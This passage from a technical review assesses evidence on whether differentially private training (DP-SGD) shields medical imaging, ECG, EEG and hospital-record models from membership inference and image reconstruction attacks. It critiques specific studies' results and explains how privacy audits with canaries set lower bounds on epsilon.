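The researchers then trained models with differential privacy, using different amounts of noise and a δ of 10⁻⁶. The attack became much less accurate, but so did the age estimates. When ε was below 100, the models could not estimate age at all. Participants' ages had a standard deviation of 7.4 years, so a model that gave everyone the average age would be wrong by roughly 6 years. Such a model would reveal nothing about any participant because it ignores the scans.

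With ε above 100, the guarantee rules out practically no attack, but this attack still became weaker. Its accuracy closely followed the gap between the models' performance on training scans and on new ones, and the noise had narrowed that gap by preventing the models from fitting the training scans so closely. An attack calibrated to each scan, such as LiRA, might still have found some members.

The loss of performance was probably larger than necessary, because Gupta and colleagues reused the learning rate from unprotected training and their dataset was small for DP-SGD. Mohammadi and colleagues found that imaging models can often stay clinically acceptable at an ε of about 10.

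### Chest X-rays from 36 simulated hospitals

In *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Ziegler, Pfitzner and colleagues (2022) tested differential privacy in federated learning, where each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated parameters to a central server, which averages them. They divided two public X-ray collections, one of adults and one of children, among 36 simulated hospitals and trained the model to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality.

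The attack reconstructed training images rather than inferring membership. The server starts with a random image and calculates the gradient it would produce. It then adjusts the image until the gradient resembles the one implied by the hospital's update. Users of a finished model can't do this because they don't see the updates. In the main test, the targeted hospital had only one training image, which makes reconstruction much easier.

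The table shows the results for two standard network designs. The researchers measured how closely each reconstruction matched the original using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. A higher PSNR means a closer match.

| Privacy level | Diagnostic AUC, DenseNet121 | Diagnostic AUC, ResNet50 | PSNR, DenseNet121 | PSNR, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.935 | 0.938 | 11.0 | 12.3 |
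| ε = 10 | 0.925 | 0.861 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| ε = 6 | 0.937 | 0.764 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| ε = 3 | 0.854 | 0.711 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| ε = 1 | 0.800 | 0.622 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

None of the reconstructions from protected models showed any visible part of the X-ray. The researchers also used a separate model to predict patients' sex from the images. Its AUC was 0.69 on reconstructions from the unprotected ResNet50, close to the 0.71 it reached on the original X-rays, but it did no better than guessing on reconstructions made at ε = 10.

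The improvement is probably larger than the table shows. The PSNR values for the unprotected models match those from the first round of training, but the researchers attacked the protected models later. After four rounds, the attack on the unprotected ResNet50 reached 18.4 decibels.

But we can't conclude that ε = 10 would prevent membership inference. Reconstruction has to recover about 50,000 pixel values, while membership inference only has to answer one yes-or-no question, so noise that ruins a reconstructed image may still leave enough evidence to infer membership. The guarantee was also loose for the smallest hospitals, where δ was 0.01.

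At the hospitals with large collections of adult X-rays, DenseNet121's AUC fell by an average of 0.03 at both ε = 10 and ε = 6, and by 0.06 at ε = 3. Its average AUC over all hospitals shows no loss at ε = 6, but that average includes hospitals with only a few test images. ResNet50 did much worse at the same privacy levels, so a hospital shouldn't assume that one design's results apply to another.

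### Three collections of small images

In the Aalborg University master's thesis *Understanding Privacy Threats in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)*, Gardikis (2025) tested membership inference on three public collections of medical images, all reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. OCTMNIST contains cross-sectional scans of the retina, RetinaMNIST photographs of the back of the eye, and PathMNIST images of colon tissue. The target model in the main experiments was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50.

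The main attack classifies an image as a member if the model's highest class probability exceeds a threshold. It doesn't use the correct label, and it applies the same threshold to easy and difficult images.

On OCTMNIST, the attack AUC was only 0.55 without protection, so DP-SGD had little to prevent. DP-SGD at ε = 2.8 lowered the AUC to 0.49, but it also lowered accuracy on new images from 92.9% to 85.2%.

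RetinaMNIST has only about 1,100 training images. The unprotected model classified 93% of its training images correctly but only 52% of new ones, and the attack AUC was 0.79. DP-SGD reduced the AUC to 0.50 even at ε = 155, which is too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Accuracy on new images rose slightly, to 54.5%, but with 400 test images this could be chance. As with the brain scans, a small amount of noise was enough to stop an attack that relied on overfitting.

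Gardikis also combined DP-SGD with other measures against overfitting. On RetinaMNIST, the models trained this way at ε = 6.2 and ε = 4.3 both had 41.75% accuracy on members and 43.5% on non-members. This suggests that both were assigning every image to the same class.

The PathMNIST result is harder to interpret. DP-SGD lowered the attack AUC from 0.68 to 0.59 at ε = 22.6, but at ε = 1.6, which requires much more noise, the AUC was still 0.58. If the attack were detecting membership, the extra noise should have weakened it further. A likely reason is that the members came from the collection's training set and the non-members from its test set. If the two sets differ systematically, for example because different laboratories prepared the tissue, the attack can separate them without detecting membership.

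Another experiment in the thesis supports this interpretation. Gardikis pooled and shuffled all the PathMNIST images before dividing them into members and non-members, and then ran an attack with one reference model. The attack AUC was 0.59 without protection and 0.50 with DP-SGD. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the target model and the attack also differed between the two experiments.

The thesis doesn't show whether DP-SGD prevents the confident identifications that matter most. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the main attack identified none of the members of the unprotected OCTMNIST and PathMNIST models, so DP-SGD had no successful identifications to reduce. The models probably made predictions for many non-members with such high confidence that no threshold could separate out the members. Each result also comes from a single training run.

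### The experiments side by side

The table gives one privacy level for each of Gardikis's collections and for Ziegler and colleagues' better design. The arrows point from unprotected to protected models.

| Study and task | Attack | ε | Attack success | Performance on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knolle and colleagues, breast density from mammograms | Membership, scored for each patient | Several, including 1 | Falls with ε, but some patients exceed the record-level limit at ε = 1 | Diagnostic AUC 0.94 unprotected |
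| Knolle and colleagues, heart findings from ECGs | Membership, scored for each patient | Several, including 1 | Falls with ε | Diagnostic AUC 0.92 unprotected |
| Gupta and colleagues, age from brain MRI | Membership, average accuracy | Below 100 | 76–83% → much lower | Error of about 3 years → no useful estimate |
| Ziegler and colleagues, abnormal chest X-rays | Image reconstruction | 6 | PSNR 11.0 → 6.5 | Diagnostic AUC 0.935 → 0.937 |
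| Gardikis, retinal scans | Membership, average AUC | 2.8 | 0.55 → 0.49 | Accuracy 92.9% → 85.2% |
| Gardikis, eye photographs | Membership, average AUC | 17.3 | 0.79 → 0.50 | Accuracy 51.8% → 52.0% |
| Gardikis, colon tissue | Membership, average AUC | 3.0 | 0.68 → 0.59 | Accuracy 89.4% → 80.4% |

In several rows, the attack and the model both performed worse, so it's unclear how much of the drop in attack success came from hiding individual records and how much from weakening the model. A fairer test would compare a protected model with an unprotected one of similar accuracy, preferably using an attack calibrated to each record.

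The guarantees also do not rule out a better attack. For the retinal scans at ε = 2.8, the Gaussian formula allows an attack AUC of about 0.68 against an individual record, far above the average AUC of Gardikis's single-threshold attack.

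## Does DP-SGD stop the attacks on sensor and tabular models?

DP-SGD stopped a working attack on models that predict how long breast-cancer patients will survive, and it lowered every patient's exposure in the ECG classifiers that Knolle and colleagues audited. There is little other direct evidence for sensor or tabular models, because most other researchers either did not attack their protected models or used attacks that had already failed on the unprotected ones.

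### How signals differ from images

Developers usually cut a long sensor recording into short windows, which often overlap, and train the model on those. If the windows last ten seconds and start every five seconds, each one shares half of its signal with the next. A 24-hour ECG cut this way yields about 17,000 windows, while a patient in an X-ray collection typically contributes only a few images.

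This overlap can make an attack look weaker than it is. Similar records from one patient seem to have had the same effect in Knolle and colleagues' first trials. If a researcher trains on a random half of the windows, about three quarters of the non-members overlap with at least one member from the same person. To find out whether a person took part, the researcher has to include all of that person's windows in the training data or leave them all out.

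An attacker can also combine evidence from many windows. If the attack AUC on a single window is 0.53, averaging the scores of 100 independent windows would raise it to about 0.77. Windows from one person are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

An ECG can also identify the person it came from. Santos, Brito and Machado (2026), in *Differentially Private ECG Heartbeat Classification*, cite a neural network that recognized people from their heartbeats with 99.28% accuracy. Ghazarian, Zheng and Rakovski (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving ECG Data Analysis with Differential Privacy*, describe how someone could exploit this to link two research databases. If one holds a person's ECG, sex and date of birth, and the other holds their ECG and postcode, matching the ECGs connects the person's sex, date of birth and postcode, which together are enough to single out 87% of US citizens.

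An attacker who steals unnamed ECGs might therefore be able to identify the patients by comparing the ECGs with smartwatch recordings. The attacker might not need the exact recording used to train the model, because recordings from the same heart look similar. None of the experiments below tests this.

### An audit of ECG encoders

*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* reports attacks on encoders, models that turn a window of signal into a list of numbers (an embedding) that other models can use for diagnosis. Developers train encoders without diagnostic labels, so the attacker doesn't need to know the patient's diagnosis.

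The researchers trained four encoders on each of five public ECG datasets. Two were contrastive encoders, which learn to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same window. The other two were masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden stretches of the signal.

The attacks scored each person as a whole, using up to 2,000 of their windows. The simplest attack used a single number per window, such as how accurately the encoder filled in the gaps. A stronger attack averaged a person's embeddings and measured how close that average was to those of the five nearest known members. This attack requires both access to the embeddings and ECGs from some people known to be in the training data.

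| Dataset | Windows | Attack AUC, one number per window | Attack AUC, embeddings of contrastive encoders | Attack AUC, embeddings of masked autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB | 344,660 | 0.56–0.94 | 1.00 | 0.61–0.75 |
| CHFDB | 215,177 | 0.58–0.76 | 1.00 | 0.55–0.71 |
| LTDB | 106,157 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.68–0.75 | 0.51–0.52 |
| MITDB | 20,017 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.66–0.68 | 0.54–0.55 |
| SHAREE | 2,296,925 | 0.49–0.64 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.52–0.58 |

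The attack separated members from non-members perfectly on two datasets, but all the non-members came from other datasets, so it may have recognized the dataset rather than the person. The researchers converted all the recordings to 250 measurements per second from original rates of 128 to 1,000, which can leave traces that an encoder can detect. They acknowledge this problem and argue that revealing which institution a recording came from is also a privacy risk. The attack on the two public X-ray classifiers had the same weakness.

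One way to check would be to repeat the attack on an encoder trained on neither dataset. If BUTQDB patients still had embeddings close to one another and far from everyone else's, the perfect score would have nothing to do with membership.

The researchers conclude that small cohorts leak the most, but their results only partly support this. Judging by the number of windows and the length of the recordings, CHFDB seems to contain 12 to 15 people and LTDB only 6 or 7, yet the attack was much weaker on LTDB.

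The tests were also very small. Several true-positive rates for BUTQDB and CHFDB are multiples of one seventh, such as 57.1% and 14.3%, which suggests that the tests used seven members and seven non-members. Perfect separation of two groups of seven would happen by chance only once in 3,432 tries, so the groups almost certainly differ. But with seven non-members, the measured false-positive rate is either zero or at least 14%, so the test can't confirm the 1% rate that the researchers aimed for.

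The audit suggests that sharing embeddings can be risky, but it provides no evidence about whether DP-SGD would help, because none of its encoders were trained with DP-SGD. It mentions differentially private training only as a possible defence for future work.

### An EEG experiment

In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) tested DP-SGD on sensor data from an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The dataset has 14,980 rows of 14 measurements each, and the target model predicts whether the person's eyes are open or closed.

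The researchers trained the target model on 45% of the rows, used another 45% for reference models and kept 10% for validation. They then ran a shadow-model attack. In a second version, the attacker also received counterfactual explanations, which show a small change to the input that would alter the model's answer.

| Training | Accuracy of the target model | Accuracy of the attack | Accuracy of the attack with explanations |
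|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96% | 58% | 77% |
| ε = 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |
| ε = 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| ε = 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| ε = 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |

With DP-SGD, the attack's accuracy fell by more than half, to 26%, but if half of the tested rows were members, a defence that hides membership should bring it to 50%. At 26%, an attacker in such a test could reverse every answer and be right 74% of the time.

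A more likely explanation is that most of the tested rows were members. Ezzeddine and colleagues don't state the proportion, but if they tested the attack on the training and validation rows, about 82% were members. An attack would then be right 82% of the time if it labeled every row a member, and 18% of the time if it labeled every row a non-member. Its accuracy would depend mostly on how often it labeled rows as members, whether or not it could tell them from non-members.

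The reported precision supports this explanation. Precision is normally the share of "member" answers that are correct, but the researchers seem to have averaged it over both answers, weighted by the number of members and non-members. Random "member" answers would be correct 82% of the time and random "non-member" answers 18%, for a weighted average of 70%. The reported values are 70% for the unprotected model and 67–69% for the protected ones. So the attack's answers may have been random both with and without DP-SGD, and DP-SGD may only have reduced how often the attack answered "member", from about 63% of rows to about 12%.

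A separate problem is that all 14,980 rows seem to come from the same person. The researchers cite Oliver Roesler's 2013 EEG Eye State dataset, which is publicly described as one continuous recording lasting just under two minutes. Learning whether a row was in the training data would reveal nothing about whether this person took part, because the person's other rows are certainly there. A non-member row could also have been recorded less than a hundredth of a second before a member row and be almost identical to it.

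The experiment therefore doesn't show whether DP-SGD can hide a person's participation. It also doesn't show that explanations help an attacker, since the higher accuracies in the last column could have the same cause. For example, the attack with explanations was more accurate at ε = 3 than without protection.

But explanations are still a concern in theory, because Ezzeddine and colleagues used the training data to build the program that generates them. DP-SGD limits what the model reveals about that data, but its guarantee doesn't extend to a second program that uses the same data without adding noise. A hospital that publishes such explanations alongside a protected model would need to protect them separately.

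### Protected sensor models that nobody attacked

Other researchers have trained sensor models with DP-SGD without running any attack. In *Privacy-Preserving Stress Detection Using Smartwatch Health Data*, Lange, Degenkolb and Rahm (2023) trained a model to detect stress from wrist signals, including pulse, skin conductance, temperature and movement. The data came from a laboratory study that recorded 15 healthy people for about 30 minutes each. The researchers trained on 14 people, tested on the one left out, and repeated this until each person had been left out once.

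| ε | Average accuracy, successful runs only | Share of runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91.9% | none |
| 10 | 78.9% | about 33% |
| 1 | 78.2% | about 50% |
| 0.1 | 71.2% | about 75% |

The averages leave out runs in which the model's accuracy was below 30%, often because it gave everyone the same answer. Counting each of these failed runs as 30% accurate lowers the averages for the protected models to about 63%, 54% and 40%. A developer could discard failed runs and keep a good one, but the discarded runs would still count towards the privacy loss.

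The stated ε also covers single data points, not people. Lange and colleagues calculated the noise as if the training set had 18,900 records, which is the number of values in one window from each of the 15 people. Hiding everything one of 15 people contributed would take far more noise, so ε = 1 doesn't show that the model hides who took part in the study.

Santos and colleagues trained a heartbeat classifier with DP-SGD on two ECG datasets. On the larger one, which has 14,552 heartbeats, the model distinguished normal heartbeats from those of patients with a heart attack with 90% accuracy at ε = 5. They present DP-SGD as a way to prevent attackers from identifying people by their heartbeats, but they did not test whether it does. Their privacy guarantee also covers only one heartbeat, and one person could contribute many, since a heart beating 70 times per minute produces 14,552 beats in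 under three and a half hours.

Their published settings also don't match their strongest results. They list only one noise multiplier, 1, with 200 passes through the data and batches of 512. Those settings would give an ε above 20 on this dataset, by the approximation given earlier for long training runs. But they report results for ε between 0.1 and 5, so they presumably used more noise in those runs.

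### Hospital records and an attack that had already failed

Tabular records avoid some of these problems, because a record is often a single row of facts about one patient or visit. *Balancing Privacy and Utility in Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study from Yonsei University in South Korea, used 100,000 diagnosis records from one hospital from 2016 to 2022. The researchers split the data by patient, so no patient's records were in both the training and test sets.

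The researchers ran three simple attacks on an unprotected model and on one trained with DP-SGD at a stated ε of about 2.5. One attack used the model's highest confidence, another used how evenly the model spread its confidence over the possible answers (the entropy), and the third used its loss. The researchers also ran a shadow-model attack on the unprotected model.

| Measure | No protection | DP-SGD |
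|---|---|---|
| Attack AUC, highest confidence | 0.503 | 0.501 |
| Attack AUC, entropy | 0.502 | 0.501 |
| Attack AUC, loss | 0.503 | 0.498 |
| Attack AUC, shadow models | 0.515 | not reported |
| Diagnostic AUC | 0.975 | 0.729 |

The simple attacks did no better than guessing against either the unprotected model or the one trained with DP-SGD, with an AUC of about 0.50. Because these attacks already failed without DP-SGD, the experiment couldn't have shown a benefit even if the protection worked perfectly. The AUC would have been about the same if a programming error had left out the noise. The shadow-model attack did very slightly better than chance on the unprotected model, but the researchers report no result for it on the protected one.

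The unprotected model may still have exposed some patients. If 100 of the 100,000 records were completely exposed and the rest not at all, the average attack AUC would rise by only 0.0005, while the uncertainty in the simple attacks' results was about ±0.03. Knolle and colleagues found this pattern in emergency-department records, where a few patients were highly exposed although the average was close to chance. Unlike LiRA, none of the Yonsei attacks calibrates its threshold to each record, so they were poorly suited to finding such patients.

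The researchers looked for exposed groups by calculating a separate attack AUC for each diagnosis. Some diagnoses scored above 0.60, mostly ones with 20 to 40 records. None of these results was statistically significant after correction for the number of diagnoses tested and for repeated records from the same patient. The researchers attribute the high scores to small samples rather than systematic leakage.

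That may be true, but the test was too weak to rule out leakage. With 15 members and 15 non-members, an attack AUC has a standard error of about 0.11, so even a true value of 0.70 would be hard to distinguish from guessing. The score for a diagnosis is also an average, so it could hide one exposed patient among 30.

How the researchers prepared the data may also have made the attack harder. They grouped ages and diagnosis codes into broader categories and removed records with rare combinations of them. They trained the model on 99,839 records, so they seem to have removed 161. Patients with unusual records tend to be the most exposed, so this may have removed some of the people an attack would have found.

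### What the protected hospital model could still do

The fall in diagnostic AUC from 0.975 to 0.729 is a better measure of what the protected model lost than its 95% accuracy, which the researchers cite when they describe its performance as clinically acceptable. The accuracy figure is misleading if the condition is rare. If 5% of patients have it, a model that labels every patient healthy is right 95% of the time. Such a model would also have a Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) of 0.05, the score the researchers report.

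The main benefit they claim for DP-SGD is that it prevents an attacker from copying the model. When they trained a second model to imitate the original's predictions, the correlation between the two models' predictions was 0.9999 without DP-SGD and about zero with it. Differential privacy does not guarantee this protection, because it limits what a model reveals about each record, not about the model itself. A model that gives nearly every patient the same low probability is also hard to copy, because its predictions vary too little for a second model to learn from.

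The stated ε of 2.5 is hard to verify. The published settings are a noise multiplier of 1.1, batches of 256 and 150 passes through the data, which would take about 58,500 steps. The approximation for long runs gives an ε of about 3 for these settings. But the reported time for each run is about one second on a graphics processor, far too short for that many steps. Either the time or one of the settings is probably wrong, and the true ε could be higher or lower.

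### Survival models and an attack that worked

Researchers can show that DP-SGD stops an attack only if the attack works without it. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Deep Survival Analyses with Differential Privacy* (Fan and Bonomi, 2023) reports such an attack on survival models. These models take facts about a patient and return a survival curve, which gives the probability that the patient will still be alive at each later date.

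The attack experiment used METABRIC, a dataset with nine facts about each of 1,904 breast-cancer patients. Learning that someone is in the dataset therefore reveals their diagnosis. Each patient has only one record, so a record-level privacy guarantee covers everything that patient contributed.

The researchers first trained one model on 80% of the patients and another on the same patients except three. For each of those three, the first model predicted a sharp drop in survival close to the time when the patient's follow-up ended. The second model's curves were less accurate. This suggested that a survival curve could reveal membership in the same way as a classifier's confidence.

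Fan and Bonomi then adapted the shadow-model attack. They trained 20 reference models on other patients from the same population and used them to train an attack model. The attack model took a patient's nine facts and the predicted probability of survival at 20 points in time, and classified the patient as a "member" or "non-member". They tested this attack on four kinds of survival model and ran each experiment 50 times.

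After ten training passes through the data, the attack was only slightly better than guessing against the unprotected models. Its accuracy rose steadily with more training and exceeded 60% against two of the four kinds of model after 100 passes. The attack's accuracy stayed at about 50% against models trained with DP-SGD at ε = 1, 4 or 8, however long the training lasted.

This is much better evidence than the Yonsei result, because the same attack worked without protection and failed with it. The predictions also remained useful. Mohammadi and colleagues list the study's integrated Brier score, which measures error over the whole survival curve (lower is better), as about 17 without protection, 18 at ε = 8 and 21 at ε = 1.

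A stronger attack might still succeed at the higher values of ε. Fan and Bonomi's attack model did not receive the patient's actual survival time, even though their first experiment suggested that members' curves drop near that time. An attacker who knew when a patient had died could check for such a drop. The attack also did not compare each patient's curve with reference models' predictions for that patient.

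The mathematical guarantee shows how much room there is for a better attack. The researchers set δ to one divided by the number of training records. Taking this as about 1/1,904 and using the formula for plain Gaussian noise, the limits for a test with equal numbers of members and non-members are roughly as follows:

| ε | Accuracy of Fan and Bonomi's attack | Highest accuracy that the guarantee allows |
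|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 50% | 57% |
| 4 | about 50% | 72% |
| 8 | about 50% | 84% |

At ε = 1, no attack can do much better than guessing, so the protection doesn't depend on how good this particular attack was. At ε = 8, the attack's low accuracy could be partly due to its weakness. The researchers also report only average accuracy, and the guarantee at ε = 8 would allow some patients to be far more exposed than others.

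### Which claims of protection hold up

For sensor data, only the claim about ECG classifiers is well supported, because Knolle and colleagues measured each patient's exposure separately. We can't extend their result to ECG encoders, which nobody in these studies trained with DP-SGD, or to EEG and smartwatch models. For those models, a developer can rely only on the mathematical guarantee. In the stress and heartbeat studies, that guarantee covers a tiny part of what each person contributed.

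Fan and Bonomi's experiment on tabular records supports the claim that DP-SGD can stop an average-case attack on small survival models, but few other studies could confirm it. Fan and Bonomi's is the only membership test on tabular patient records that Mohammadi and colleagues' review of work up to March 2025 consistently classifies as using DP-SGD. The review also lists one membership test on sensor data, which used a different method of adding noise.

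The Yonsei study neither supports nor undermines the claim for hospital records. A more informative experiment would use the emergency-department records from the audit by Knolle and colleagues, which include patients known to be highly exposed. That team trained protected models only on mammograms and ECGs, so it remains unknown how much noise would protect those patients and how well a model trained with that much noise could predict who needs a hospital bed.

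## Why do some studies find no benefit, and how can the protection be tested?

DP-SGD barely weakened the attack in one experiment on COVID-19 X-rays, and the attack did better than the guarantee allows. *Privacy in Practice* (Lange, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) concluded that differential privacy has a limited effect on real membership inference attacks. But an attack can beat a valid guarantee only by chance, so the result suggests a problem with either the measurement or the training.

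### An attack that beat the limit

The researchers trained classifiers on 3,616 X-rays from COVID-19 patients and 5,424 normal ones. They used two sizes of ResNet, with and without pretraining on other images, and trained each version without protection and at ε = 10, 1 and 0.1, with δ = 10⁻⁴. To simulate a very well-informed attacker, they gave the attack all the training and test images, labeled by which set each came from. They ran four attacks 100 times each and reported the most successful one.

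The attack's mean advantage was 0.23–0.25 without protection and still 0.20–0.22 at ε = 0.1. At that ε, the general limit on advantage is 0.05, and the formula for plain Gaussian noise gives a limit of only about 0.016. The attack also exceeded the older, looser limit of about 0.105 that Lange and colleagues used.

Chance is unlikely to explain such a large excess. A single model can exceed the limit, which applies to the average over many training runs, but with 1,356 test images the standard error of the advantage at a fixed threshold is only about 0.015. Having several X-rays from one patient could also push an attack above a limit that covers single images, but the same excess appeared on handwritten digits, which don't come from patients.

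Lange and colleagues offer a different explanation, taken from Yeom and colleagues. In practice, a model's errors on its training data do not exactly follow a Gaussian distribution, so an attack sometimes does better than theory predicts.

This can't explain the excess, because the limit doesn't depend on any assumptions about the model's errors. The proof in Lange and colleagues' appendix uses only the definition of differential privacy. Yeom and colleagues did assume Gaussian errors, but in a separate calculation that predicts how well one attack works against an overfitted model. An attack can do better than predicted without violating any privacy guarantee.

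### A floor in the measurement?

In the same experiment on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, some of the protected models were only about 10% accurate, no better than answering with the same digit every time. The attack still had an advantage of about 0.15 against them. A model that cannot tell digits apart is unlikely to have memorized thousands of individual images, so the attack may produce a positive score even when the model has not memorized its training data.

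An earlier version of the same paper, which used one type of attack, shows a similar pattern:

| Training | Mean advantage, COVID-19 X-rays | Mean advantage, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.12–0.13 | 0.34–0.38 |
| ε = 10 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.13–0.14 |
| ε = 1 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.12–0.14 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.12–0.13 |

On MNIST, DP-SGD removed most of the advantage, and the remaining advantage matched the X-ray figures almost exactly. If leakage caused it, it should have kept falling as ε dropped from 10 to 0.1, and two such different tasks would probably not have ended up at the same value. A floor in the measurement would produce both the plateau and the match. This is an inference from the published numbers, and Lange and colleagues interpret the plateau as a real feature of the models.

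Picking the best of several results is one way to create a floor. Suppose an attack has no information at all, but the researcher chooses its threshold using the same records that measure its success. Some threshold will always look better than guessing, and the best of four such attacks will look better still. The approximate average advantages would be:

| Records tested | One attack | Best of four independent attacks |
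|---|---|---|
| 50 members, 50 non-members | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 100 of each | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 500 of each | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 of each | 0.03 | 0.04 |

So selection could produce an advantage of 0.20, but only if the best result came from a small group of images, which is possible. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of COVID-19 in X-Ray Images* (Lange, 2022), the master's thesis that preceded the paper, describes an attack program that also tries each class separately, as well as the correctly and incorrectly classified images. A classifier with 97% accuracy misclassifies only about 40 of the 1,356 test images. Selection explains the results for the MNIST models with 10% accuracy less convincingly, because their groups would all be large unless the program tested the attack on only a fraction of the images.

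The other possibility is a fault in the private training. If the advantage of 0.20–0.22 is real, the true ε must be at least 0.4, four times the stated value. But a training fault doesn't easily explain how a model that learned almost nothing could leak so much, so a measurement floor seems more likely.

Two control experiments could settle whether the attack's advantage reflects membership. One assigns membership at random, as Askari and Golnari did, and the other attacks a model trained on entirely different images. If the advantage stayed near 0.2, it would be unrelated to membership.

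Until someone runs such a control, the X-ray experiment can't show whether DP-SGD helped. If the floor is around 0.2, the unprotected models leaked only slightly more than the attack could detect, and DP-SGD may have removed all of that leakage. The researchers recommend using such measurements to choose a weaker guarantee where it makes no practical difference, for example ε = 10 instead of ε = 1. They still prefer ε = 10 to no protection, because someone may find a better attack. But a measurement that gives the same result at every ε is no evidence that the weaker guarantee is equally safe.

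### When a weak attack makes a defence look good

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and credit a defence when an attack failed because it was weak. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* reports that earlier tests of five defences without mathematical guarantees underestimated leakage by a factor of about ten. This was partly because the tests used weak attacks and averaged their results over all records.

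The paper illustrates the averaging problem with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It announces whether one particular person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. For a dataset of $|D|$ records, any attack on it satisfies

$$TPR \le FPR + \frac{1}{|D|}$$

With 50,000 records, the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence would pass almost any test based on averages. Adding records would make it look even safer, although it never protects the person it identifies.

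The researchers also used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure how exposed each photograph was. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 4% of members overall, but it found the most exposed photograph in 99.9% of the models trained on it. Many of the most exposed photographs were again mislabeled, such as people labeled "truck", or unusual, such as a boat on land.

Few hospitals could train 20,000 models to test a defence. The paper proposes adding a few hundred artificial records, called canaries, that should be about as exposed as the most vulnerable real record. Each canary goes into the training data of a random half of the models, and the researcher measures the attack's success on the canaries alone. With 500 canaries and 64 models, this gives 32,000 guesses, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

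The choice of canaries strongly affects the result. In the CIFAR-10 test, 500 random photographs gave a true-positive rate of about 4%, similar to the rate for the whole dataset. The 500 most exposed photographs gave 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few. Photographs with random wrong labels gave a rate close to the 99.9% for the single worst case.

The canaries must also differ from one another. If a researcher adds hundreds of pictures of boats on land, the model learns that boats can be on land and can fit the pictures without memorizing each one. For the same reason, a hospital testing an X-ray model should not use hundreds of images of one rare condition. Randomly mislabeled X-rays avoid the problem because they share no general pattern for the model to learn. Mislabeling would not work for a model trained without labels, such as the ECG encoders.

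The attack must also suit the defence. One of the five defences replaces a model's confidence values with random ones while keeping the classes in the same order. Attacks that rely on confidence values then fail, but an attack that uses only the predicted class can still work, because the defence doesn't change the predicted class.

Even a strong attack can become outdated. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?*, found that calibrating a model's loss by comparing it with that of reference models can make some obvious non-members look like members. Their attack, RAPID, therefore uses both the original and the calibrated loss. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 5.1% of members on CIFAR-10, about 2.5 times as many as the offline version of LiRA, with 1/25 of the computation. A developer who had tested a model only with offline LiRA would have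 underestimated how many members an attacker could identify.

Combining several attacks, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces this risk. But a developer who reports only the highest of many scores may create the kind of floor that probably affected the COVID-19 experiment. Developers can avoid both mistakes by choosing the attack and its threshold on one set of records and measuring its success on another.

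### How an audit sets a lower bound on ε

The guarantee limits how well an attack can do, so a successful attack shows that ε can't be below a certain value. This is how a privacy audit can check the stated ε. Rearranging the limit on the true-positive rate gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\left(\frac{TPR-\delta}{FPR}\right)$$

If an attack identifies 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the ratio of the two rates is 10, so ε must be at least about 2.3. A model with a stated ε of 1 would therefore fail the audit.

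*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* stresses that the two rates must describe the most exposed record, and that the randomness must come from the training process, not from the choice of record. In the simplest version, the auditor works with a single canary:

1. Train many models with the canary and many without it, using exactly the program under test.
2. Choose an attack and a threshold using some of these models.
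3. Attack the remaining models and count the true and false positives.
4. Calculate a lower confidence limit for the true-positive rate and an upper one for the false-positive rate.
5. Put these two limits into the formula.

The confidence limits make a large difference. Suppose the attack's rates are exactly 5% and 0.5%:

| Models tested | True positives | False positives | Lower bound on ε, 95% confidence |
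|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with the canary, 1,000 without | 50 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 with, 10,000 without | 500 | 50 | 1.9 |
| No sampling error | 5% | 0.5% | 2.3 |

The number of models also limits how large an ε an audit can demonstrate. With 100 models of each kind, as many as Knolle and colleagues had for each record, even an attack that made no errors would show only that ε is at least 3.3. With 1,000 of each, it would show that ε is at least 5.6, so neither audit could disprove a stated ε of 8, even if the program added no noise at all. Using many canaries in each model takes less computation, but the canaries can affect one another, and the statistical analysis has to account for those effects.

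A low lower bound on ε doesn't show that a model is safe. If an audit shows only that ε is at least 0.2, the true value could still be 200.

Lange's thesis mistakes low attack success for a privacy guarantee. It converts each attack AUC into what it calls an empirical privacy budget, $\ln(AUC/(1-AUC))$. This formula gives a valid lower bound on ε when δ is 0, provided the AUC comes from a proper audit. The unprotected X-ray models selected for the final comparison scored at most 0.18, which the thesis describes as a strong privacy guarantee, well within the target of ε = 1, but these models had no guarantee. The thesis also suggests that a developer concerned only with these attacks could use the unprotected model, which had 97.6% accuracy. That conclusion relies on the average success of an attack without reference models, which reveals little about the most exposed patients.

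### Faults that break the stated guarantee

Lange's thesis gives enough detail about its training to show where a program can diverge from its privacy accounting. It doesn't describe these training choices as faults, and none of them is unusual.

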